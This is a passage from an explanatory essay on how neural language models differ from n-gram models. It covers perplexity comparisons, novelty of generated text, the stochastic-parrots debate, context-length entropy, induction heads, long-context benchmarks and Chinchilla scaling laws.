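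The paper's main result on Brown, a perplexity of 252, came from averaging the network's probabilities with those of a trigram model. The best network alone reached 268. On the news text, the averaged model scored 109 against 117 for the best n-gram model, and Bengio and colleagues reported no figure for the network alone. They inferred from the benefit of averaging that the two models make errors in different places, which fits the later gains from adding infini-gram counts to Llama-2. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a recent version of the combination, in which a fixed table of n-gram continuations supplies an extra input to a transformer, the type of network behind current LLMs.

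Sharing parameters only helps if contexts have something in common. If chance alone determined what could follow each context, learning what follows "cat" would not help predict what follows "kitten". *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers on artificial languages with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities of this kind, and they did worse than methods based on counting. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) analyses artificial languages with a hidden hierarchical structure. A learner that reconstructs this structure from correlations between tokens needs far less text than a counting method, which ignores the structure and has to sample every context. Experiments are needed to determine which of these two kinds of language English more closely resembles.

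### The same context with a different estimator

Chelba and colleagues isolated the effect by fixing the number of context words and changing only the method that turns those words into probabilities. Their main network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a context one word at a time and updates an internal state after each. An LSTM normally carries this state along indefinitely, but they cleared it before every prediction and then fed in only the last *n* − 1 words, so the network had the same information as an n-gram model of the same order.

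Test perplexities on the Penn Treebank and on the far larger One Billion Words benchmark were:

| Order *n* | Treebank: Kneser-Ney | Treebank: feed-forward network | Treebank: LSTM | Billion Words: Kneser-Ney | Billion Words: LSTM, one layer | Billion Words: LSTM, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 143 | 127 | 103 | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| 9 | 143 | 125 | 94 | not reported | 54 | 51 |
| 13 | not reported | 125 | 91 | not reported | 49 | 46 |

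On the Penn Treebank, replacing Kneser-Ney smoothing with an LSTM cut the perplexity of a 5-gram model by 28%, even though fewer than one in ten of the five-word sequences in the test set had occurred in training. Longer contexts improved the LSTM further but did not improve Kneser-Ney. With twelve words of context, the LSTM did slightly better than the perplexity of 95 reached by an ordinary LSTM that could look back to the start of the sentence.

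The feed-forward network, which follows the design of Bengio and colleagues, barely improved with longer contexts. A simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time like the LSTM but has a simpler internal state, reached only 127 at order 9. Vectors and shared weights are therefore not enough to make good use of a long context, which also depends heavily on how the network combines the vectors.

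On the larger corpus, the LSTM's advantage at order 5 disappeared. The one-layer LSTM was slightly worse than Kneser-Ney, and the two-layer LSTM matched it. A plausible reason is that many short contexts occur often enough in a billion words for their counts to be reliable, so similarity helps less. Going from four words of context to twelve reduced the LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. Chelba and colleagues did not report Kneser-Ney at these lengths on the larger corpus, so the evidence that counting could not have gained as much comes from the Treebank, where Kneser-Ney stopped improving, and from the low counts for long sequences even in web-sized text. The LSTM perplexities may also be a little too high, because the researchers reused settings from the ordinary LSTM without tuning them.

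The value of generalisation and the value of a longer context depend on each other. With a longer context, an n-gram model mostly meets sequences that it has no counts for. A network restricted to four words predicts little better than an n-gram model once there is enough text to count. The LLM's advantage therefore can't be divided into one fixed share for generalisation and another for context.

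### How far n-grams still describe the predictions

A network could in principle compute little more than n-gram statistics, since learning these is a good way to lower the loss. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares transformers' predictions with counts from their training text to find out how close they come to this. One model had 160 million parameters and was trained on machine-written children's stories, and another had 1.4 billion and was trained on Wikipedia.

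Nguyen's rules are more flexible than those of an ordinary n-gram model. A rule can keep each of the last seven tokens, drop it or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed "the", any token, then "dog", on the assumption that the adjective does not matter. For every prediction, Nguyen picked from 378 distinct rules the one whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's, then checked whether both gave the same token the highest probability.

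| Rules available | Same top choice, children's stories | Same top choice, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Stupid backoff, applied every time | 57% | 44% |
| Best of the contexts made of the last tokens, up to seven | 65% | 53% |
| Best of the contexts that may also skip tokens | 71% | 59% |
| Best of the contexts that may also use wildcards | 79% | 68% |

Only the first row corresponds to a program that could run in place of the transformer. In the other rows, Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and with hundreds of candidates some agreement is easy to get. Nguyen calls the results a description of the predictions, not an explanation, because they give no way to tell in advance which rule will apply. The rise from row to row still shows that much of what looks like a departure from n-grams consists of choosing which context words to ignore. A fixed backoff rule cannot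 do this because it always drops the oldest word first.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, report an even closer fit. They tested more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters on words in sentences absent from the training text. Three factors explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to these words: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and the similarity of its vector to those of the words before it. As training progressed, the models' predictions first resembled those based on single-word frequencies, then on word pairs, then on longer sequences. Larger models moved further away from predictions based on short sequences.

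This is strong evidence that n-gram statistics remain a large part of what a neural model computes, but it does not show that the models are equivalent. The third factor uses word vectors, which no count table has. Most words in ordinary sentences are also fairly routine, so the unexplained 2% could include many of the predictions that a correct answer or a working program depends on. Nguyen thinks leading LLMs clearly go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

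### New sequences of words

Another way to test for generalisation is to check whether a model's output already exists in its training text. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) built a search index of the Pile, a collection of 334 billion tokens, and looked up 500 texts generated by Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile. They compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile's cutoff date.

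| Length of sequence | New in the model's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model rarely repeated long passages, though it did so more often than people did. Many of the repeats were software licences and standard opening lines of code, including one 64-token stretch that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Larger models repeated more, as did models run at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of ten-token sequences were new.

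These figures rule out the idea that an LLM mainly retrieves passages. They are weaker evidence of generalisation than they may seem, because a bigram generator also routinely produces new sequences. One trained on just two sentences produced "The cat saw the cat saw the dog chased the cat". The 8% figure for new pairs is harder for a count model to match, because it can't produce a pair absent from its corpus without smoothing, and smoothing adds such pairs only by drawing the second word without regard to the first. However, the count does not distinguish apt new pairs from mistakes.

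Later studies therefore added some measure of quality. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the share of new sequences with a quality score from GPT-4o, whose scores agreed moderately well with human ratings. On stories, lines of poetry and practical puzzles, models without post-training scored lower on the combined measure than each task's reference texts. Larger models scored higher, mainly because quality rose while the share of new sequences changed little. Post-training raised both quality and the share of new sequences. In the poetry task, it raised the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.39 to 0.62, about the level of the references, and the share of new five-token sequences from 41% to 71%. Raising the temperature also produced more new sequences, but past a certain point the loss of quality outweighed the gain.

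In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers judged expressions from human-written and machine-written fiction. An expression counted as creative if it was both original and sensible in context. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, the writers judged about 91% not to be creative. In text from two open models, more unusual expressions were less likely to make sense in context, but human text did not show this pattern. Some of the creative expressions used ordinary word sequences, such as a character's remark that "even when you're here, you're not here".

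A sequence of words that is new can still repeat an idea from the training text. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, searched the training text of two small model families for passages with a similar meaning to the models' output. They found that the models drew on that text over much longer stretches than exact matching had suggested. However, when models from one family continued the opening of a human document, their output was about as far from the training text as human writing is. Post-training increased this distance, even among answers that an automatic test had marked correct. That test may have accepted some wrong answers. In one example, it accepted a more novel answer that warned of a blockage from swallowed gum, although the gum passes through the body according to the reference answer.

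To count as evidence of generalisation, an output should be both new and correct, by a standard that does not depend on how it reads. A computer-checked mathematical proof meets this standard far better than a new turn of phrase.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues make the best-known argument that LLMs are not so different from n-gram models. They grant that transformers use much longer contexts and can stay on topic for paragraphs. But languages pair forms with meanings, they argue, and the training text contains only the forms. In their view, a language model, unlike a human speaker, has nothing to convey and no idea of what the listener knows. Any coherence in its output therefore comes from readers, who interpret text as the work of a mind because all the text they met before was. They say the model is "haphazardly stitching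 together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They also point to experiments in which systems lost their apparent understanding once researchers removed accidental clues from the tests.

Harnad's 1990 thought experiment illustrates the point about form. Someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, but each definition leads only to more symbols and never to the things they stand for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the comparison and describes the field as deeply divided on the question.

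The objection makes two claims, and the evidence bears on them differently. The first, about mechanism, is that language models work by "stitching together sequences". This accurately describes an n-gram generator, and Bengio and colleagues had described n-gram models in nearly the same terms, as gluing together short overlapping pieces of training text. They designed their network to generalise in another way. A model that predicts "milk" after "kitten drank" from sentences about cats is still using statistics of text, but it is not reusing a stored sequence.

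Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism directly in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by describing invented languages to five models or model settings in plain English, without any examples of the desired output. The rules combined rare or unknown features, so following familiar word patterns would often give a wrong answer. The models' output shifted in the direction the rules required, and in some translation tasks it matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied a lot between models, and the shifts were weaker in the one that had only been pretrained. The researchers present this as proof that some abstraction from meaning exists, but not that models understand as people do. The results refute a strong version of the parrot claim, that surface patterns explain everything. Bender and colleagues might fairly reply that following a rule is still manipulation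 of form.

The other claim is about meaning and intent, and the replies to it are philosophical. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for grounding because it comes from particular linguistic theories. The paper follows the linguist Mańczak in defining a language as the totality of its texts, and argues that LLMs have faults because language is all they model. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that models have no commitment to truth, but argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits models that write out intermediate steps, since they gain information from their own output and parrots do not.

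Measurements of perplexity or novelty cannot settle whether a system means what it prints. That dispute matters for questions such as who is accountable for a false statement, which Bender and colleagues raise themselves. It is less useful for explaining the gap between n-gram and neural text generators, because a bigram table and a freshly pretrained network have both learned from form alone. If learning from form alone held a model back, it would hold both back equally.

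## What a longer context adds

Chelba and colleagues' LSTM predicted much better with twelve words of context than with four. LLMs can take in tens of thousands of words, and some can take in far more. How much the longer context helps depends partly on the network and partly on the language, because the previous page can help a model predict the next word only if the two are related.

*Conditional entropy*, or *H_n*, is the uncertainty that remains about the next token for a predictor that knows the previous *n* tokens:

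H_n = average of −log₂ P(next token | previous n tokens)

Here P is the true probability in the language, not a model's estimate. Base-2 logarithms give *H_n* in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Shannon's *F_N* is the same quantity with the index shifted by one, so *H_n* never rises as *n* grows. A model that sees *n* tokens can't have an average loss below *H_n*, and any excess comes from the model's errors.

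In the two-sentence corpus about the dog, the cat and the bird, token frequencies alone leave 2.58 bits of uncertainty, which is *H_0*. With one token of context, only "the" and "cat" can be followed by more than one token. "The" fills a third of the positions and leaves 1.5 bits, while "cat" fills a sixth and leaves 1 bit, so *H_1* is 0.67 bits. *H_2* is 0.33 and *H_3* is zero. *H_3* reaches zero because each three-token context occurs only once in this tiny corpus, and English in general is not that predictable. The same problem occurs in larger corpora at slightly longer contexts, so researchers instead run a good neural model over the text and use its loss as an upper bound on *H_n*.

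### How far back the text still matters

In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and he concluded that their uncertainty stopped falling once they could see about 100 letters of context. Hilberg argued in 1990 that the same data fitted a steady decline with no sign of levelling off. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2026), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek repeated the guessing game with four transformers of 1 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and one they trained themselves.

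On web pages, the loss was still falling slowly at a context of about 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,700 words. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the models had almost the same loss. The fourth, which had seen at least a hundred times less training text, had a higher loss but followed the same pattern. Wikipedia articles also became steadily easier to predict as the context grew, while the loss on poetry seemed to level off.

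About half of the decline in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that they could predict with near certainty. Scheibner and colleagues call this "emergent certainty", and they saw no sign of it at short range, where prediction depends mostly on spelling and grammar. Names and phrases that a text has already used probably explain part of the effect. In the model that the researchers trained, the loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while the loss at long contexts improved slowly throughout training.

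In that study, long contexts occurred only late in a text, and later parts might be easier to predict for other reasons. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) removed this doubt by scoring the same 32 tokens repeatedly, each time with more of the preceding text. It tested four models with up to 70 billion parameters on 500 old books and 500 scientific documents, cut off at about 131,000 tokens. The loss fell with each of twelve doublings of the context.

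The gain from each doubling shrank in proportion to C^(−η), where *C* is the context length and η was between 0.27 and 0.38, depending on the model and the type of text. With η at 0.3, each doubling helps about 19% less than the one before, and after ten doublings the gain is an eighth of what it was. For computer code, however, the gain per doubling stayed roughly level up to about 1,000 characters before it began to shrink, which fits the trouble Goldberg's 20-character model had with brackets.

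Scheibner and colleagues raise the possibility that distant text helps simply by making the topic clearer. Lufkin and colleagues cut the context into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffled all of them except the nearest one. This mostly preserves the topic, yet the context became less informative, especially with small chunks. Some of the loss may come from the models' difficulty with scrambled text, which looks nothing like their training data, but the order of distant passages seems to matter too. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, reproduces the dependence on context length with randomly generated grammars, so nested structure like that of sentences may be enough to produce it.

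According to Lufkin and colleagues, the information that a stretch of text carries about the next stretch of equal length grows as a power of that length, and no Markov chain of finite order can sustain this growth indefinitely. LLMs are also finite-order chains, so they can only approximate text with this property. Their advantage over n-gram models is that they condition on enough preceding text to cover the full range of lengths anyone has measured.

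### How training data extends the usable context

A model can learn to use a distant token only if its training text contains enough evidence that the token matters. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used this idea to derive a formula for how loss falls with the number of training tokens, *P*.

They began with the link between tokens that are *n* places apart. For each pair of tokens, they compared how often the two occur at that distance with how often they would by chance. The strongest pattern in these differences weakens with distance in proportion to n^(−β). Any estimate from a limited sample also contains random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√P, as in an opinion poll. A link over distance *n* is visible only if it is stronger than this noise:

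n^(−β) > c/√P, where c is a constant

Solving for *n* gives the longest usable distance, or horizon, *n\**:

n\* ∝ P^(1/2β)

The remaining uncertainty also falls as a power of the context length, so that H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ), where *H_∞* is the level it would reach with unlimited context. If the network makes good use of everything within its horizon, its loss is close to the value of *H_n* at *n\**. Substituting the formula for *n\** gives:

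loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

Both exponents are properties of the text rather than the network. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them in TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style networks on increasing amounts of text from each collection, and Llama-style networks on TinyStories.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
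|---|---|---|
| γ (fall in uncertainty with context) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β (fall in correlation with distance) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/2β | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Exponent fitted to the first five points of the learning curve (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Growth of the horizon with ten times the text | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Fall in excess loss with ten times the text | 35% | 28% |

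The predictions match well, although on TinyStories the fitted exponent drifted down to between 0.149 and 0.175 when the fit included the largest datasets. The researchers expect the law to fail once the horizon approaches the length of the network's window. The loss curves for each context length looked quite different, but they nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled them using β and γ.

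The test is not entirely independent, because γ has to be estimated from trained models. It can't be estimated from direct counts, for the same reason that *H_3* came out as zero in the toy corpus. The horizons were also only a few tens of tokens long. It is still unknown whether the same law holds for models with trillions of training tokens and windows of 100,000.

Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models not to follow the law, because they learn too slowly within their horizon. The formula implies that a network trained on TinyStories needs about 3.4 times as much text to extend its horizon from 16 tokens to 32. The same step multiplies the number of possible contexts in an n-gram table by 8,192^16, or more than 10^62, given the 8,192-token vocabulary used in these experiments. A pair of tokens 32 places apart may recur often enough to reveal a link, even though the 30 or so tokens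 between them are different every time.

### When a short memory is enough

Average loss can make a short memory look better than it is. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that a Markov model can do well on average even if the source has very long dependencies. Let *I* be the mutual information between past and future, meaning the number of bits the entire past reveals about the entire future. The best Markov model of order ℓ then has an average loss at most *I*/ℓ bits higher than that of an ideal predictor that knows the source and remembers the entire past.

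The reason is that when the model predicts a symbol badly, that symbol provides information about the past outside the model's context, and it stays in the context for the next ℓ predictions. Only *I* bits of this information are available, so the model soon stops predicting badly.

A source that repeats the same 1,000 random binary digits forever has dependencies that never fade, but its cycle has only 1,000 possible positions, so *I* is at most about 10 bits. A Markov model of order 100 therefore has an average excess loss of at most 0.1 bits. (About 20 digits will nearly always identify the position.) However, the theorem concerns the best possible Markov model, and learning one by counting can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with ℓ. In English, Lufkin and colleagues found no limit to the shared information over the lengths they measured, so a Markov model's excess loss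 should fall more slowly than 1/ℓ.

A low average error can hide failures on the few tokens that depend on distant text. Suppose a 1,000-token contract opens by allowing 45 days for payment and repeats the deadline in its closing clause. A model with a short memory might give the second "45" a probability of 0.001, and one with a long memory 0.99. If they predict the other 999 tokens equally well, their perplexities differ by only 0.7%, but the first model will almost certainly get the deadline wrong. Sharan and colleagues concluded that average error is a poor measure wherever long-range dependencies matter, because it gives too much credit for guessing words like "a" and "the". They suggested testing models at selected points, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to rarer words.

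### Attention as a weighted lookup

An LSTM has to squeeze everything it has read into an internal state of fixed size. A transformer instead keeps separate vectors for every token in its context and consults them through *attention*. An attention head, one of many such units in each layer of the network, computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head multiplies its query *q* with the key *k* of each token up to that point, number by number, and adds up the products. It then turns these scores into weights:

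weight of token j = e^(q·k_j) / (sum of e^(q·k_i) over all tokens i so far)

output = sum of weight of token j × v_j over all tokens j so far

An ordinary lookup returns the one entry whose key matches exactly, whereas attention returns a blend of all the values, weighted toward the best matches, which may be one token back or 50,000. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) points out that a token's contribution depends on both its weight and its value. Attention takes a lot of computation because each token has to be compared with all those before it. For a context of 100,000 tokens, that is about 5 billion comparisons per head.

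Combining two heads produces a simple way to learn from the prompt. Take this prompt, with every word and full stop as one token:

*Ask Mirelda Quopp about the boiler. Her office is upstairs. Mirelda*

A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into the later token's vector. The vector at "Quopp" now includes the fact that "Mirelda" came just before. At the end of the prompt, a head in a later layer forms a query from "Mirelda" that matches any position marked as following "Mirelda". If "Quopp" scores 5 and the other twelve tokens score 0, "Quopp" gets a weight of e^5 / (e^5 + 12), or 0.93. The head then raises the probability of "Quopp", and the model produces it next. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "Quopp" and the final "Mirelda" have no information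 in common until the first layer has copied it.

The later head is an *induction head*. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. They stress that the rule works for any A and B, including names that no training text contained, so it is not a stored table of n-grams. An n-gram model could produce the same literal repetition with a second table of counts from the current document. But induction heads can also respond to a word that only resembles A, which exact counts can't do.

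Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed early, over a short period in which the models also became much better at using context. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of this ability. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational, and they hypothesized that induction heads account for most learning from context.

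Later work narrowed that hypothesis. Given "hot cold, tall short, early", a model should continue with "late", which it can't copy from the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, traced this kind of learning mainly to *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task itself, such as giving the opposite. They tested twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads clearly reduced accuracy. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed on.

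Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the fall in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of induction heads grows as the context gets longer. Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

### Text that no corpus contains

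Customers usually pay for a language model to work on particular material, such as a draft contract or a company's source code. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) lists long documents, code repositories and records of earlier interactions among the contexts that models now have to handle. Much of this material is private and some of it is newly written, so no training corpus can include it.

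An n-gram model uses only the last few tokens of such material. An instruction at the top of a contract to move every deadline by two weeks falls outside that window long before the first deadline. A longer window wouldn't solve this, because the text isn't in the training data and the model would back off to the last few words, as even infini-gram usually did.

An LLM can follow an instruction in its prompt without any change to its parameters, so the supplier can train one model and each customer can adapt it by supplying text. Olsson and colleagues say that being able to use one model for many tasks without further training notably changes the basic economics of training. A count-based product would need new counts for each customer's vocabulary and wording, and most customers don't have enough text to count.

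### How well models use long windows

A model that accepts a long document may still use it badly. *ATLAS* (2026) argues that tests should distinguish how much text a model accepts from how well it uses that text, and should measure how performance declines as the text grows.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared how well 26 models answered questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them were less accurate with the longer text, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of such inventions rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. Task difficulty also matters. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on simple tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their performance collapsed as the tasks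 became harder.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence, with results from 30 models on contexts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Finding a stated fact in a long text is now almost a solved problem for the best models, but keeping track of changes is much harder. In one task, the text describes balls hidden under cups on 100 tables, then a long series of swaps, and the model has to say where the balls on one table ended up. A person could do this with pen and paper. At 512,000 tokens, leading models, including GPT 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, often did no better than a naive guess on this and two similar tasks.

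The models also did poorly at learning patterns, such as a player's habits at rock-paper-scissors, from many examples, although more examples should make that easier. Performance on the tracking and pattern tasks fell by as much as 80% as the context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

The cup task needs only a small, fixed amount of memory however many swaps there are, much as the even process needs one bit. In the reasoning that Yen and colleagues inspected, many models wrote out the swaps one by one until they ran out of room. This suggests that training had not given them a compact rule that works over very long sequences. But the researchers had told the models not to rely on code, and a few lines of code would solve the task exactly. Newer models have also come out since, so the scores are better evidence of which uses of context are hard than of the current limits.

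Training on longer contexts can make a model worse at some tasks. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens from long books, changing only the length of the training window. Next-token prediction was best with a window of about 8,000 tokens. Scores on tests of language understanding, and of knowledge without documents to consult, were best at about 2,000 tokens and fell with longer windows. The researchers explain that a model can lower its training loss either by storing information in its parameters or by reading it from the context, so storage is less necessary when the context is long and informative.

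They found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on exam questions accompanied by documents. Models trained with more relevant documents answered better when given helpful documents, but worse when given misleading ones or none.

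## What a broad training corpus adds

When the context lacks information a task needs, a model has to rely on what its parameters retained from the training text. A big corpus isn't necessarily varied, and a varied one doesn't necessarily match the task, though people often credit the results to size.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that predicts the next word of its discharge letters. A billion words of football reports would be a large corpus, but it would be uniform and hardly match the letters. A thousand old discharge letters would match very well but contain little text. A web crawl is both large and varied, and it includes medical pages that match fairly well. Because web crawls usually gain size and variety together, comparing an old model with a new one can't show whether size or variety helped.

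### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula for the effect of amount dates from 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, and in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they described the final loss as a sum of three terms:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest possible loss, which corresponds to the entropy of the text, Shannon's *H*. The *N* term is the extra loss from too small a network, and the *D* term is the extra loss from too little text.

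Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for print had made things worse. The corrected law is:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With 5 billion tokens, D^0.3658 is about 3,531, so the data term is 2085.43/3,531, or 0.59. This multiplies the perplexity by e^0.59, or 1.81. The same calculation for larger corpora gives:

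| Training tokens | Data term | Perplexity compared with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.591 | 81% higher |
| 50 billion | 0.254 | 29% higher |
| 500 billion | 0.110 | 12% higher |
| 5 trillion | 0.047 | 5% higher |

Each tenfold increase in text removes 57% of whatever data term is left. (The last row is an extrapolation, since Hoffmann's training runs used between 5 and 500 billion tokens.)

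The law mattered at the time because it showed that developers were dividing their computing budgets badly between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. The best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher had only one or two. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on about four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

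The ratio has held up better than the formula. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the 2022 paper's model sizes were ambiguous, with possible figures differing by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever figures they used. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that general-purpose regression methods predicted Hoffmann's results better than the three-term formula did. The constants also depend on the kind of text. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) gives a data exponent of 0.298, so ten times as much code only halves the data term. In the same paper, a rival formula with a floor of zero instead of 0.22 fit the data slightly better, which is a reason not to read much into *E*.

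*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. That ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company that expects heavy use of its product may do better to train a smaller model on much more text.

*D* is only a number of tokens, so the formula can't distinguish a medical textbook from football reports. Variety and match need other evidence.

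### Why n-gram builders wanted matching text

Text from one field adds little to an n-gram table for another, and it can make the table's predictions worse. Suppose a corpus of biology papers contains "the cell membrane" 30 times and "the cell wall" 10 times, with no other continuations of "the cell". The table gives "membrane" a probability of 0.75. Adding crime novels in which "the cell door" occurs 60 times lowers that probability to 0.3, which is too low for biology papers. Most of the novels' other entries are for contexts that biology papers never use. Builders therefore looked for text similar to what they wanted to predict and gave more weight to the sources that matched best.

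Monz's Arabic-to-English system, with its 5-gram table built mostly from news, scored 50.5 BLEU on news and 34.0 on web text. The table doesn't explain the whole gap, because the system had also learned its translations mostly from news, and the web text may have been harder to translate. Monz also tried adding a second table that counted sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun. It raised the news score by only 0.38 points and lowered the web score by 0.13, even though English grammar is much the same in a newspaper and on a web forum. Monz argued that such a table is too insensitive to context because it discards the words themselves.

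A neural network with a long context can better predict what follows "cell", because it also uses words from earlier in the document, such as "enzyme" or "warden". It can therefore train on the crime novels without predicting "door" in a biology paper. It may even benefit from the novels, since training on either kind of text adjusts the same weights, and both kinds contain lists, comparisons and references to things named earlier.

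### Structure learned from unrelated text

A strict test of this kind of transfer is to train on text that shares no subject matter with the task. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), networks trained first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later training in several domains and at several model sizes. An n-gram table built from the abstract sequences alone would have no entries for English contexts.

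*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different types of procedural data improved different skills. Earlier researchers had used tasks as simple as copying the input. The paper also cites evidence that, for a model with a billion parameters, text in formal languages is more useful per token than natural language. It suggests that computer code has proved so useful in pretraining because programs combine small parts into larger ones and nest them inside each other.

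Ordinary training corpora mix all these ingredients, so it is hard to tell which documents a model's answer depends on. One could remove a document, retrain the model and see how its answer changes, but it is impossible to do this for millions of documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead used *influence functions*, which estimate the change from the slope of the loss. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic (such as (7 − 4) × 7), the slope of a line, and linear equations.

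The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found the results of individual steps in lower-ranked documents.

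The documents that ranked high instead showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, the top 100 included a document with the method in code or formulas for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, which divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1 as one of its steps. Documents that raised the probability of one slope answer also tended to raise the others, whatever the numbers were. So JavaScript code can help a model answer a school exercise written in prose.

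The study is weaker evidence for a general skill of reasoning. Documents that influenced one type of calculation mostly did not influence another in a similar way. Material from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange was ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training text overall, and other code was twice as common. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers *less* probable, so adding more of it may not always help. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the training text. Ruis and colleagues admit that rare documents outside the sample could contain the answers, though they think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers.

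### Capable networks trained on narrow text

The opposite experiment keeps the type of network and restricts the text. TinyStories, one of the collections that Cagnetta and colleagues used, consists of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li introduced it in 2023 and found that transformers with fewer than 10 million parameters, when trained on it, could write fluent, consistent stories several paragraphs long.

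A model can therefore learn correct grammar and simple plots without a broad corpus or billions of parameters. But it cannot learn contract law or Python from such stories alone. Training it on ten times as many would keep lowering its loss on new stories without teaching it either subject, so a low loss on narrow text is weak evidence of usefulness elsewhere. Even the stories depended partly on broad training, because two broadly trained models wrote them.

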